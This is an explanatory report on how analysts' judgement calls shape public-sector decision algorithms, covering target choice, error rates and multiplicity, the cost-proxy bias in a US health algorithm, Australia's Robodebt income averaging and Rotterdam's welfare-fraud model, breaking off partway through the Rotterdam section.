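# Analysts' Judgement Calls in Public-Service Algorithms: How They Change Decisions and How to Make Them Visible

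## What analysts decide when they build a decision system

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide which benefit claims to check, which families to visit and which grades pupils receive. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) applies the term to any technology that relies on machine learning or explicitly programmed rules to inform or carry out government actions. Many of these systems make predictions. Analysts fit a statistical model to records of past cases and use it to give each new case a numerical risk score. The agency then acts on the cases with the highest scores.

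Before a decision system can be used, analysts have to decide what the model predicts, which records go into it, and how high a score must be before a caseworker opens the file. Competent people disagree about all of these decisions. The affected people, those about whom the system makes or informs a decision, are subject to whichever options the analysts chose.

### From policy aim to action

In an invented example, a town pays a housing benefit, and errors in some applications lead it to pay too much. The benefits office has staff to check about one application in five, and it asks two analysts for a model to select which ones to check. The office has already decided to use a predictive model, a choice that is easy to overlook because, as Levy and colleagues point out, it is so basic. It could instead have selected applications at random, or rewritten the question on the form that most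 people get wrong.

The analysts first need to choose a target, the outcome they train the model to predict. If the agency wants to stop paying out money by mistake, they could predict any error in an application, an overpayment above 500 euros, or a finding of fraud. A pensioner who forgot to mention a small second pension has made an error, but probably hasn't been overpaid by more than 500 euros and wouldn't be found to have committed fraud. Levy and colleagues argue that if the agency has not settled beforehand which outcome matters, the people who build the model make policy when they pick the target.

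The analysts then prepare the data. Each past case needs a label, which is the recorded value of the target for that case. Here, the labels come from earlier checks. Some of the old applications have no income figure. The analysts can drop those cases, enter zero, fill in the typical income of similar households, or leave the gap and mark the figure as missing. They cannot check which option comes closest to the truth, because the missing incomes are not in the file.

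Then they choose variables, the pieces of information about each case that go into the model. Suppose the number of times an applicant has moved house in three years improves the predictions a little. Including it also raises the scores of people in insecure housing. The analysts can measure the gain in accuracy, but they must judge whether it justifies checking people more often because they have had to move.

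The analysts try four common types of model: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables; a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions; a random forest, which averages many trees; and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. All four are about equally accurate, but they do not select the same applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. The analysts then choose on other grounds, such as which model they can explain to a caseworker or which software they already know.

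The threshold is the score at or above which the office acts. Present staffing allows 200 checks per 1,000 applications, but the office could instead do 100 thorough checks or 300 quick ones. Finally, to evaluate the model, the analysts must decide what counts as success (money recovered, errors found, honest applicants spared a check) and what to compare the model with, since a random draw is easier to outperform than an experienced caseworker.

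Levy and colleagues treat such stages as an analytic tool and note that development is iterative in practice. For example, an analyst who sees only a handful of fraud findings in the records may well go back and change the target.

### Elastic and subjective choices

This report sorts these decisions using two working terms, neither of them established. An *elastic choice* is an analysis choice with a range of defensible options. A *subjective choice* is an analysis choice that rests on a judgement about meaning or values, which more data would not settle.

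The rule for missing incomes is elastic but hardly subjective. Four rules are defensible today, but the office could find out which comes closest by phoning a few hundred of the applicants and asking what they had earned. Whether to count a clerk's typing mistake as fraud by the applicant is subjective but not elastic, because the answer depends on what "fraud" means rather than on data, and only one answer is defensible. The threshold is both elastic and subjective. With more data, the office could better estimate how many honest applicants it will check for each error it finds, but how many it should accept is a matter of values, and reasonable people will give different numbers.

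Analysts can often narrow an elastic choice with a test or a better data set. If the choice is also subjective, a test can only show the trade-offs between the options, and someone with the authority to decide still has to pick one.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the office runs one version of its model on 1,000 applications, 100 of which contain errors. The model flags 200 applications for checking, and 60 of those contain errors.

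| | Real error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all applications that contain a real error (100 of 1,000, or 10%). The *true positive rate* is the share of faulty applications that the model flags (60 of 100, or 60%). The *false positive rate* is the share of correct applications that the model flags (140 of 900, or 15.6%).

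Of the 200 applicants the model flags, 140, or 70%, have done nothing wrong. The false positive rate is only about one in six because it measures the share of all correct applications that are flagged. Correct applications outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so a small share of the correct ones is still a larger group than most of the faulty ones. The share of flags that are wrong rises as errors become rarer. With the same true and false positive rates but only 20 faulty applications in 1,000, the model would flag 12 of them along with about 152 correct ones, and about 93% of its flags would be wrong.

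Whether the model in the table is good depends on what it is compared with, and an agency could truthfully report either of two comparisons in its annual report. Checking 200 applications at random would find about 20 errors, while the model finds 60, three times as many. But the model classifies 820 of the 1,000 applications correctly (60 plus 760), and an office that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly.

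Analysts often summarise a model by its *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that it scores a random true case above a random false one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives a rough AUC if "flagged" and "not flagged" are treated as the only two scores. The 100 faulty and 900 correct applications make 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one faulty and one correct application. The faulty one scores higher in 60 × 760 = 45,600 pairs, and the two tie in 60 × 140 + 40 × 760 = 38,800. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (45,600 + 19,400) / 90,000, or about 0.72. The full range of scores would usually give a somewhat different figure, because it would break most of the ties. An AUC computed from the full scores does not depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but cannot show how many people a given threshold will wrongly flag.

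### How the choices multiply

The table describes one system, but the analysts could have built 144 different systems (3 × 4 × 4 × 3) from three possible targets, four rules for missing incomes, four types of model and three thresholds. A second defensible list of variables would double the count to 288.

Many of the 144 may flag nearly the same applications, so the count alone doesn't show how much their results differ. To find out, the office would have to run them all and compare the results, which is the idea behind multiverse analysis. But the differences can be drastic. Levy and colleagues describe research on subsidies meant to keep a sudden loss of income from ruining a household. Slightly different plausible ways of formalising the problem could completely reverse the order in which households should get help, even though the aim and the instrument stayed the same.

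### The same worry in science

Much of the thinking about such choices comes from psychology and statistics, where researchers worried about false findings. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the many decisions a researcher makes during a study about when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which other variables to adjust for. They looked at how researchers in roughly 30 articles from one journal had discarded reaction times as "too fast". Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, while others dropped anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

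Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect to measure how often this freedom produces false findings. A single test at the usual 5% level should produce one 5% of the time. A researcher who can choose between two outcome measures or their average gets a false finding 9.5% of the time. If the same researcher can also add ten observations per group when the first result is not significant, choose whether to adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate reaches 60.7%. Simmons and colleagues also used such freedoms on data from 20 real students, and obtained a statistically significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made the listeners nearly a year and a half younger.

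That researcher tries several analyses and keeps the one that works. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one test. Write *y* for the data and *φ* for the analyst's choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes a test *T*(*y*; *φ*). One who makes sensible choices after looking at the data computes *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), and would have run a different test if the data had been different. Their example is a study of whether Democrats do better on a maths problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. In both cases the researcher runs one test and reports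 it honestly, but the 5% significance level no longer guarantees a 5% false-positive rate. The analysts in the benefits office are in much the same position if they choose a rule for missing incomes after seeing which one makes the model look best.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, then measured how much honest analysts' results differ when they have little reason to hunt for a significant result. They asked 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, to use the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players, 3,147 referees and 146,028 player–referee pairs, with skin tone rated from photographs. Each team designed its own analysis, got comments from other teams that had not seen its results, and could then revise.

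The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means equal odds of a red card and 2 means that the darkest-skinned players have double the odds of the lightest-skinned. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other teams' ratings of their methods explained the spread in estimates.

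The full range overstates how much most of the estimates differed. The two highest were very imprecise (one had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66), the other 27 lay between 0.89 and 1.71, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Some of the spread probably also came from the target problem, because the wording of the question allowed teams either to compare red cards by skin tone alone or to ask whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently. Another dispute, of a kind familiar from work with administrative records, was over adjusting for a player's club and league. Several teams had done this, but the file gave the club and league at the time of data collection, not when the referee showed the card.

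*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) addressed the concern that organisers pick contentious questions for such exercises by taking a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five independent analysts reanalysed each one. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The typical published claim therefore holds up better than the football study might suggest, but all the analysts reached the original conclusion in only 34 of the 100 studies.

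It is also hard to tell afterwards which choices changed the results. In a study by Breznau and colleagues (2022), many teams analysed the same question about immigration policy. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the elements that the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which reanalysed the data from published papers, suggests this is partly because the choices that matter most are often routine ones that authors barely discuss. A public agency's document that defends only the three or four best-known decisions may therefore leave out the one that moved people on or off the list.

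### When the result is a decision about a person

A reader of the football study can look at all 29 estimates and take the middle one, but an applicant for housing benefit is assessed by only one system. If it flags her, a caseworker asks for her bank statements and her payment may be delayed. She cannot take her application to a different office with different analysts. Levy and colleagues observe that in local government in the United States, people with the least money have the most contact with such systems, partly because they have fewer private options, and that they often get neither notice nor a chance to opt out.

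A model also applies its analysts' choices, such as how to handle missing incomes, to every case, this year and next. Twenty caseworkers who each have their own idea of what looks suspicious will make inconsistent decisions, but no one person's idea affects every case.

Scientists have some prospect of converging on an answer, because other researchers can go back to the data. Convergence is harder in public services, which often lack an agreed outcome. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of child welfare, notes that a person's life can stabilise and destabilise several times, which makes it hard to say what a successful outcome would be. Outsiders may also never learn what choices the analysts made. Many agencies buy their systems from private vendors, and Levy and colleagues relay a warning that policy decisions then become part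 of a purchasing contract, exempt from the record-keeping and public involvement that the law often requires when an agency sets policy itself.

Even the people in charge of a system can lose sight of the choices behind it, or find it convenient to. Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff. Levy and colleagues report that the system worked as designed, applying rules set by the hospital's own decision-makers, but personnel there blamed a "very complex algorithm" that they said had not worked properly.

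## Choosing what to predict

A policy may aim to "help those most in need", but no agency records need directly. Analysts therefore choose a recorded outcome as a proxy for need and make it the model's target. Researchers call translating an aim into a question a model can answer *problem formulation*. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for instance, analysts had a child-welfare tool predict whether a child would be removed from home, and Amsterdam's welfare check used an "investigation worthy" label.

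Several targets usually fit one aim, because the aim has several parts. A household in need may be behind on rent, ill or out of work, and the housing office, the hospital and the job centre each hold data on one of these problems. Even an outcome that sounds like a plain fact needs a definition. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that a lender who wants to predict default must first decide how many months of missed payments count as default.

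### How a team settles on a target

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas describe this happening at a large US e-commerce and media company that they do not name. One of them worked in its data science team for six months in 2017. The project belonged to a subsidiary that collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan, and sells those details ("leads") to car dealers. The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

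The staff agreed that a good lead was a person the dealer could finance. Dealers have different approval rules, so the team first planned to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each person. But dealers had little reason to tell the company whom they had approved, and few did. The team turned to credit scores, since people with higher scores are more likely to get a loan. The company had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and these were ranges whose boundaries varied by supplier. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that approval became much more likely above 500, so the team reduced the task to predicting whether someone's score was over 500.

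That did not work either. Many people fell between 476 and 525, and within that range the models were barely better than chance at separating those above 500 from those below. Free tax data did not help. The team would have had to buy commercial credit data to find out whether they would help, and decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

Data, cost and convenience drove each change of target, and Passi and Barocas report that nobody on the team explicitly debated the ethics. With the original target, most people had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the model would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice. With the credit-score target, people with scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, but dealers might have had to consider some people they used to turn down. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer.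 They call such translations of a goal into a target "elastic", because the stated goal stayed recognisably the same while its practical meaning changed.

This was one project at one company, but analysts closer to public services describe similar pressures. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The data scientists judged a possible target by whether it captured the concept they cared about, how simple it was, how well a model could predict it, whether it would carry over to other settings, and what resources it required. Only the first criterion concerns the policy aim. When a target failed any of them, the data scientists swapped it for another, combined several outcomes into one, or sometimes gave up the project.

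### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Neither study could measure who would have gained or lost under a different target. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could measure this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* because they had the inputs, scores and later outcomes of a commercial algorithm in live use. US health systems use it to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

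The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It asked the doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, and it appeared to do this about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

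The researchers then compared how sick patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Black patients were also sicker at equal scores on measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

The gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A larger share of the spending on Black patients went to emergency visits and dialysis, and a smaller share to surgery and specialists. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to research on distrust and on how doctors perceive Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient.

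To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
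| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models perform similarly on the usual measures, and each of the three outcome columns varies by less than five percentage points. Obermeyer and colleagues think an analyst could justify any of the targets as a measure of who would benefit. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

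The study also included a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illness in the year being predicted, which would not be available when making a prediction. The 26.7% in the table is therefore a better guide than the 46.5% to what changing the target alone would have achieved.

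Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random at each score level would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At equal scores, the Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, and the researchers and manufacturer planned to build on this in a future version. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* later used the same comparison to define an unbiased algorithm as one for which patients with the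 same score have the same basic needs. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe widely deployed tools that still predict cost.

### Mixing several targets

An agency can combine several targets instead of picking one, and may then select people it would not have selected using any of those targets alone. Suppose the invented town has five applicants for two places on a tenant support programme. One model predicts how far each applicant will fall behind on rent, and another predicts how likely each is to lose their home. The analysts put both predictions on a scale from 0 to 100.

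| Applicant | Rent arrears | Loss of home | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 85 | 87.5 |
| Ben | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Carla | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Dov | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| Eva | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |

Ben owes a lot to a housing association that rarely evicts anyone. Dov owes little, but his lease is about to end. If the town predicts arrears, the places go to Ana and Ben. If it predicts loss of home, they go to Ana and Dov. If it gives both outcomes equal weight, they go to Ana and Carla, who is third on both lists.

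If the weight on arrears is *w*, the weight on loss of home is 1 − *w*. Carla scores 70 whatever the weights. Ben scores 30 + 50*w*, so he beats Carla only if *w* is above 0.8. Dov scores 80 − 50*w*, so he beats her only if *w* is below 0.2. Ana gets a place and Eva doesn't, whatever the weights. Whether Ben, Carla or Dov gets a place depends on *w*, which somebody in the office has to choose.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues call this *multi-target multiplicity*. In general, a person's score is α₁*ŷ*₁ + α₂*ŷ*₂ + … + α*ₖŷₖ*, where each *ŷ* is the prediction for one target and the weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. With the number of places fixed, they define ambiguity as the share of people whose selection changes for some choice of weights. In the example, it is three in five. People like Ana and Eva are "stable points". The agency can justify its decisions about them more strongly,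 because no weighting of the accepted targets would have changed the result.

They applied the method to a partly synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Ambiguity across the three targets was nearly 5%. When they kept one target and allowed slightly less accurate models of it, ambiguity was only a little over 1% for chronic conditions and a little over 2% for total costs. The paper defines the 5% as a share of all patients and the smaller figures as shares of the selected patients, so the exact ratio means little. Still, when the programme took the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every weighting.

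Analysts can also use this freedom to pursue a goal. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found them to be 5% on total costs and 95% on chronic conditions. The selected group still accounted for a reasonable share of each outcome. An agency that did this would have to defend the weights openly, because it would have chosen them for their effect on who is selected.

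Some agencies already combine several targets. Allegheny County's tool for prioritising housing help adds up the predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits within a year. Adding them is a judgement call, because it counts one jail booking as equal to one spell of inpatient care. When predictions are on different scales, the method used to make them comparable also affects who is selected.

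### Are proxies good enough?

It can be reasonable to use a proxy such as cost. Agencies already record such measures, the data arrive soon enough to train and update a model, and outsiders can check the predictions against them. The care programme was also partly meant to cut costs. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Liu and colleagues reject the idea that choosing cost was naive. Hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers, so cost is a natural thing to predict.

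But the hospital had also recorded diagnoses and test results, so its analysts could have trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Chronic conditions are also a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to get a diagnosis, so a count of recorded conditions probably misses some of the same patients that cost does.

Timeliness is a stronger argument, since some of the most important outcomes take years to appear. A college that wants to help struggling students cannot wait to see how their careers turn out, so it may predict graduation instead. It then assumes that graduation tracks how well students do in their later careers, which it can check only with students from earlier years.

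The claim that proxies can be audited needs the most qualification. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have passed the hospital's algorithm. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that it would also have passed conventional validity tests. Passi and Barocas explain more generally that if the training and test data contain the same mislabelling, nobody can tell from those data when the model is wrong.

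A useful audit therefore needs a second measure of need from another source. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) proposes checking before deployment what the target measures and for whom, and says that linking insurance claims to clinical data would have exposed the problem with using cost as the target. Such a check can use a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used the same health-cost problem to test a method for finding distorted targets. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets. An agency that has made a comparison like this for each group can defend its proxy much better than one that can only say the data were available.

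### Can the agency change what it predicts?

Even a good measure of need can send help to the wrong people, because those with the greatest needs may not benefit the most. Health systems that use the cost algorithm assume that the neediest patients will gain the most from the programme. Liu and colleagues use two examples to explain when a forecast is enough. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain, because the umbrella works whenever it rains. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with and without it.

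In symbols, *Y*(0) is a person's outcome without help, *Y*(1) is the outcome with help, and *X* is what the agency knows about the person. Risk-based targeting ranks people by the expected value of *Y*(0) given *X* and helps those with the worst expected outcomes. Benefit-based targeting ranks them by the expected value of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) given *X*. The two approaches pick the same people if those at highest risk also gain the most.

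Predicting who will stay on benefits longest may not identify whom services will help, as unemployment services in the United States show. A profiling system predicts how long claimants will stay on benefits, or how likely they are to use them up, and claimants with high scores must attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2003 study by Black and others of one such model, which predicted better than earlier models in other states. The predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so a more accurate forecast would have done little to direct the services to the claimants who gained from them.

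In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) compared the two approaches using five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but much of the variation in benefit was unrelated to risk.

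Sharma and Wilder gave their model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate an agency that could estimate benefit accurately. Targeting by benefit then did substantially better than targeting by risk, even when the estimates were biased or the policymaker gave extra weight to people who were worse off. But no real agency has outcomes in advance, and without them most of the trials did not contain enough information to estimate individual benefit well. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle is the lack of large, detailed data sets, and that big administrative files may be more useful for this purpose than researchers had thought.

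Risk remains the popular target partly because an agency can learn to predict it from records that predate the programme. Predicting risk is sometimes enough. In Los Angeles County, researchers predict who will become homeless so that outreach workers can offer them cash. Liu and colleagues argue that the county needs only this forecast if a large payment prevents homelessness for almost anyone who receives it. Records that include past help are harder to use. If some earlier claimants received training, a model that ignores this predicts outcomes under the old mix of services, and its predictions may be wrong when the agency changes that mix.

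An agency may also decide to help the people at highest risk even though others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons for this, but want agencies to state and debate them. The choice between risk and benefit is therefore subjective. The unemployment service could learn from a trial how many more claimants would find work if it gave places to those who gain most, but it would still have to decide whether that justified passing over people who face the longest time without a job.

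## Collecting, cleaning and coding the data

Once analysts have chosen a target, they need records to measure or predict it. Agencies collected most of these records for other purposes, so someone has to match names across databases, fill gaps and turn caseworkers' notes into numbers. These steps can affect how governments treat people, even though many of them look clerical. In Australia, dividing a person's yearly income into equal parts led the government to claim unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. In Rotterdam, many smaller steps helped determine which welfare recipients the city investigated for fraud.

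### Spreading a year's income over its fortnights

Australia pays working-age benefits each fortnight and reduces them when the recipient earns more than a set amount in that fortnight. Recipients report these earnings themselves. The tax office holds a separate figure from each employer, which may be only a total for the financial year. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared the two sets of figures to find people it had overpaid. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

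Robodebt used a fixed rule, not a model fitted to past cases. If the figures differed and the recipient did not supply better ones, the department divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights it covered and treated each share as the income for that fortnight.

Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She earns nothing in the other 13 fortnights, and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight only in those fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$300 in a fortnight.

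| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights without pay |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$250 |
| "Debt" | None | A$350 |

Mia's averaged income is A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight, which is A$700 above the limit, so the rule cuts each payment by A$350. Over 13 fortnights this creates a debt of 13 × A$350 = A$4,550, more than half the benefit she received. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total demanded to A$5,005.

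Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same benefit rules, someone who earns A$600 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, but reports no income for either, has received A$150 too much. Averaging gives an income of A$300 for each fortnight, and therefore no debt. It is dependable only for people who earn about the same in every fortnight of the period.

Few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. Whiteford, who analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme, summarised the results on the policy blog Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable for under 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment and adult student payments, and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. Of those with variable incomes, more than 80% had periods when their income differed from their own average by over A$200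 a fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose court case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had been in much the same position as Mia. She worked full-time for the first half of the financial year, then left to study and claimed a student payment, but the department averaged her wages over the whole year.

### How a fallback became the normal method

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of the earlier practice by the Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. A mismatch used to start a manual review. Compliance officers picked the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment, contacted each recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give details of each payment. They averaged income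 only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched what they had earned.

Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, using as little staff time as it could. It now treated the employer's total as the main evidence of income, and recipients had to disprove it. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

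Officials described averaging as a last resort for when a recipient did not provide the missing figures, so how often they used it would depend on how many people replied. In pilots in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than was assumed in the budget. The department went ahead anyway. It wrote to former recipients at the addresses it had on file, and people who had moved never saw the letter. By late January 2017, 76% of the people the online system had processed, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

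Replying did not always help. The letter asked recipients to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned in the period. Some people confirmed a yearly total because it was correct, without having been warned that the system would then average it. The system could also count the same wages twice because of an ordinary cleaning error, when it failed to recognise that two versions of an employer's name belonged to the same business.

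The department's own results could hide these problems. It reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Some of those debts existed only because of averaging, so neither the 80% figure nor the 20% error rate that critics inferred from it could show how many debts were real.

Averaging income without confirmation was never a defensible option, so it was not an elastic choice. The Social Security Act based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people would get help in the fortnights when they earned nothing. Human Services also had evidence that averaging was inaccurate. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The Royal Commission accepted that averaging could be legitimate if other evidence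 showed that the person's income had been regular.

### Who knew about the averaging

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and law, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a ministerial brief noting that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the government would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet ministers who knew only the proposal had little chance of noticing that they were approving a new way to fill in missing data.

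The Royal Commission distinguished between the officials who devised the method and their seniors. Two of those officials believed that the department had always used averaging to calculate debts, and the commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that this use was unlawful. But it found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, had known that the proposal was misleading and kept silent. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why a new law was no longer needed. In 2017, officials from both departments deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office about the earlier legal advice when it investigated complaints about the scheme.

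The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the anti-corruption commission's report, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions they had made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

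### What the scheme cost

The government stopped the scheme in November 2019. It later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to refund what it had collected. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, which approved the latest class action settlement, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had recovered about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. Some of them did owe money, and the settlement has a separate category for people whose correctly recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount taken. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to that death.

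A first settlement in 2021 paid about A$112 million. Documents that the Royal Commission later made public supported the stronger claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. If the government took more than a claimant owed, the claimant can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Claimants who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can choose A$1,000 if they show that Robodebt caused them loss. Both groups can ask for an individual assessment instead. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

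According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, and the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Turning caseworkers' notes into variables

Robodebt had one decisive data rule, and anyone who knew of it could redo the calculation by hand. In a learned model, hundreds of data choices can each change a score a little. Rotterdam used such a model between 2017 and 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained and analysed the model, and summarised its findings in *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

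The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture. It used gradient boosting to combine 500 decision trees, each with at most nine questions, into a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked every recipient by score and referred the top 10% for investigation, though they typically investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Some had to send bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits, where investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a repayment demand or loss of the benefit.

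The model had 315 variables. Some were facts such as age, but many came from what caseworkers had written or thought about a recipient. These included whether the recipient could convince and influence others, whether they lacked drive, and how long the caseworker expected them to take to find a job. A caseworker's note about signs of low self-esteem, perhaps written to get the recipient some help, could raise their fraud score.

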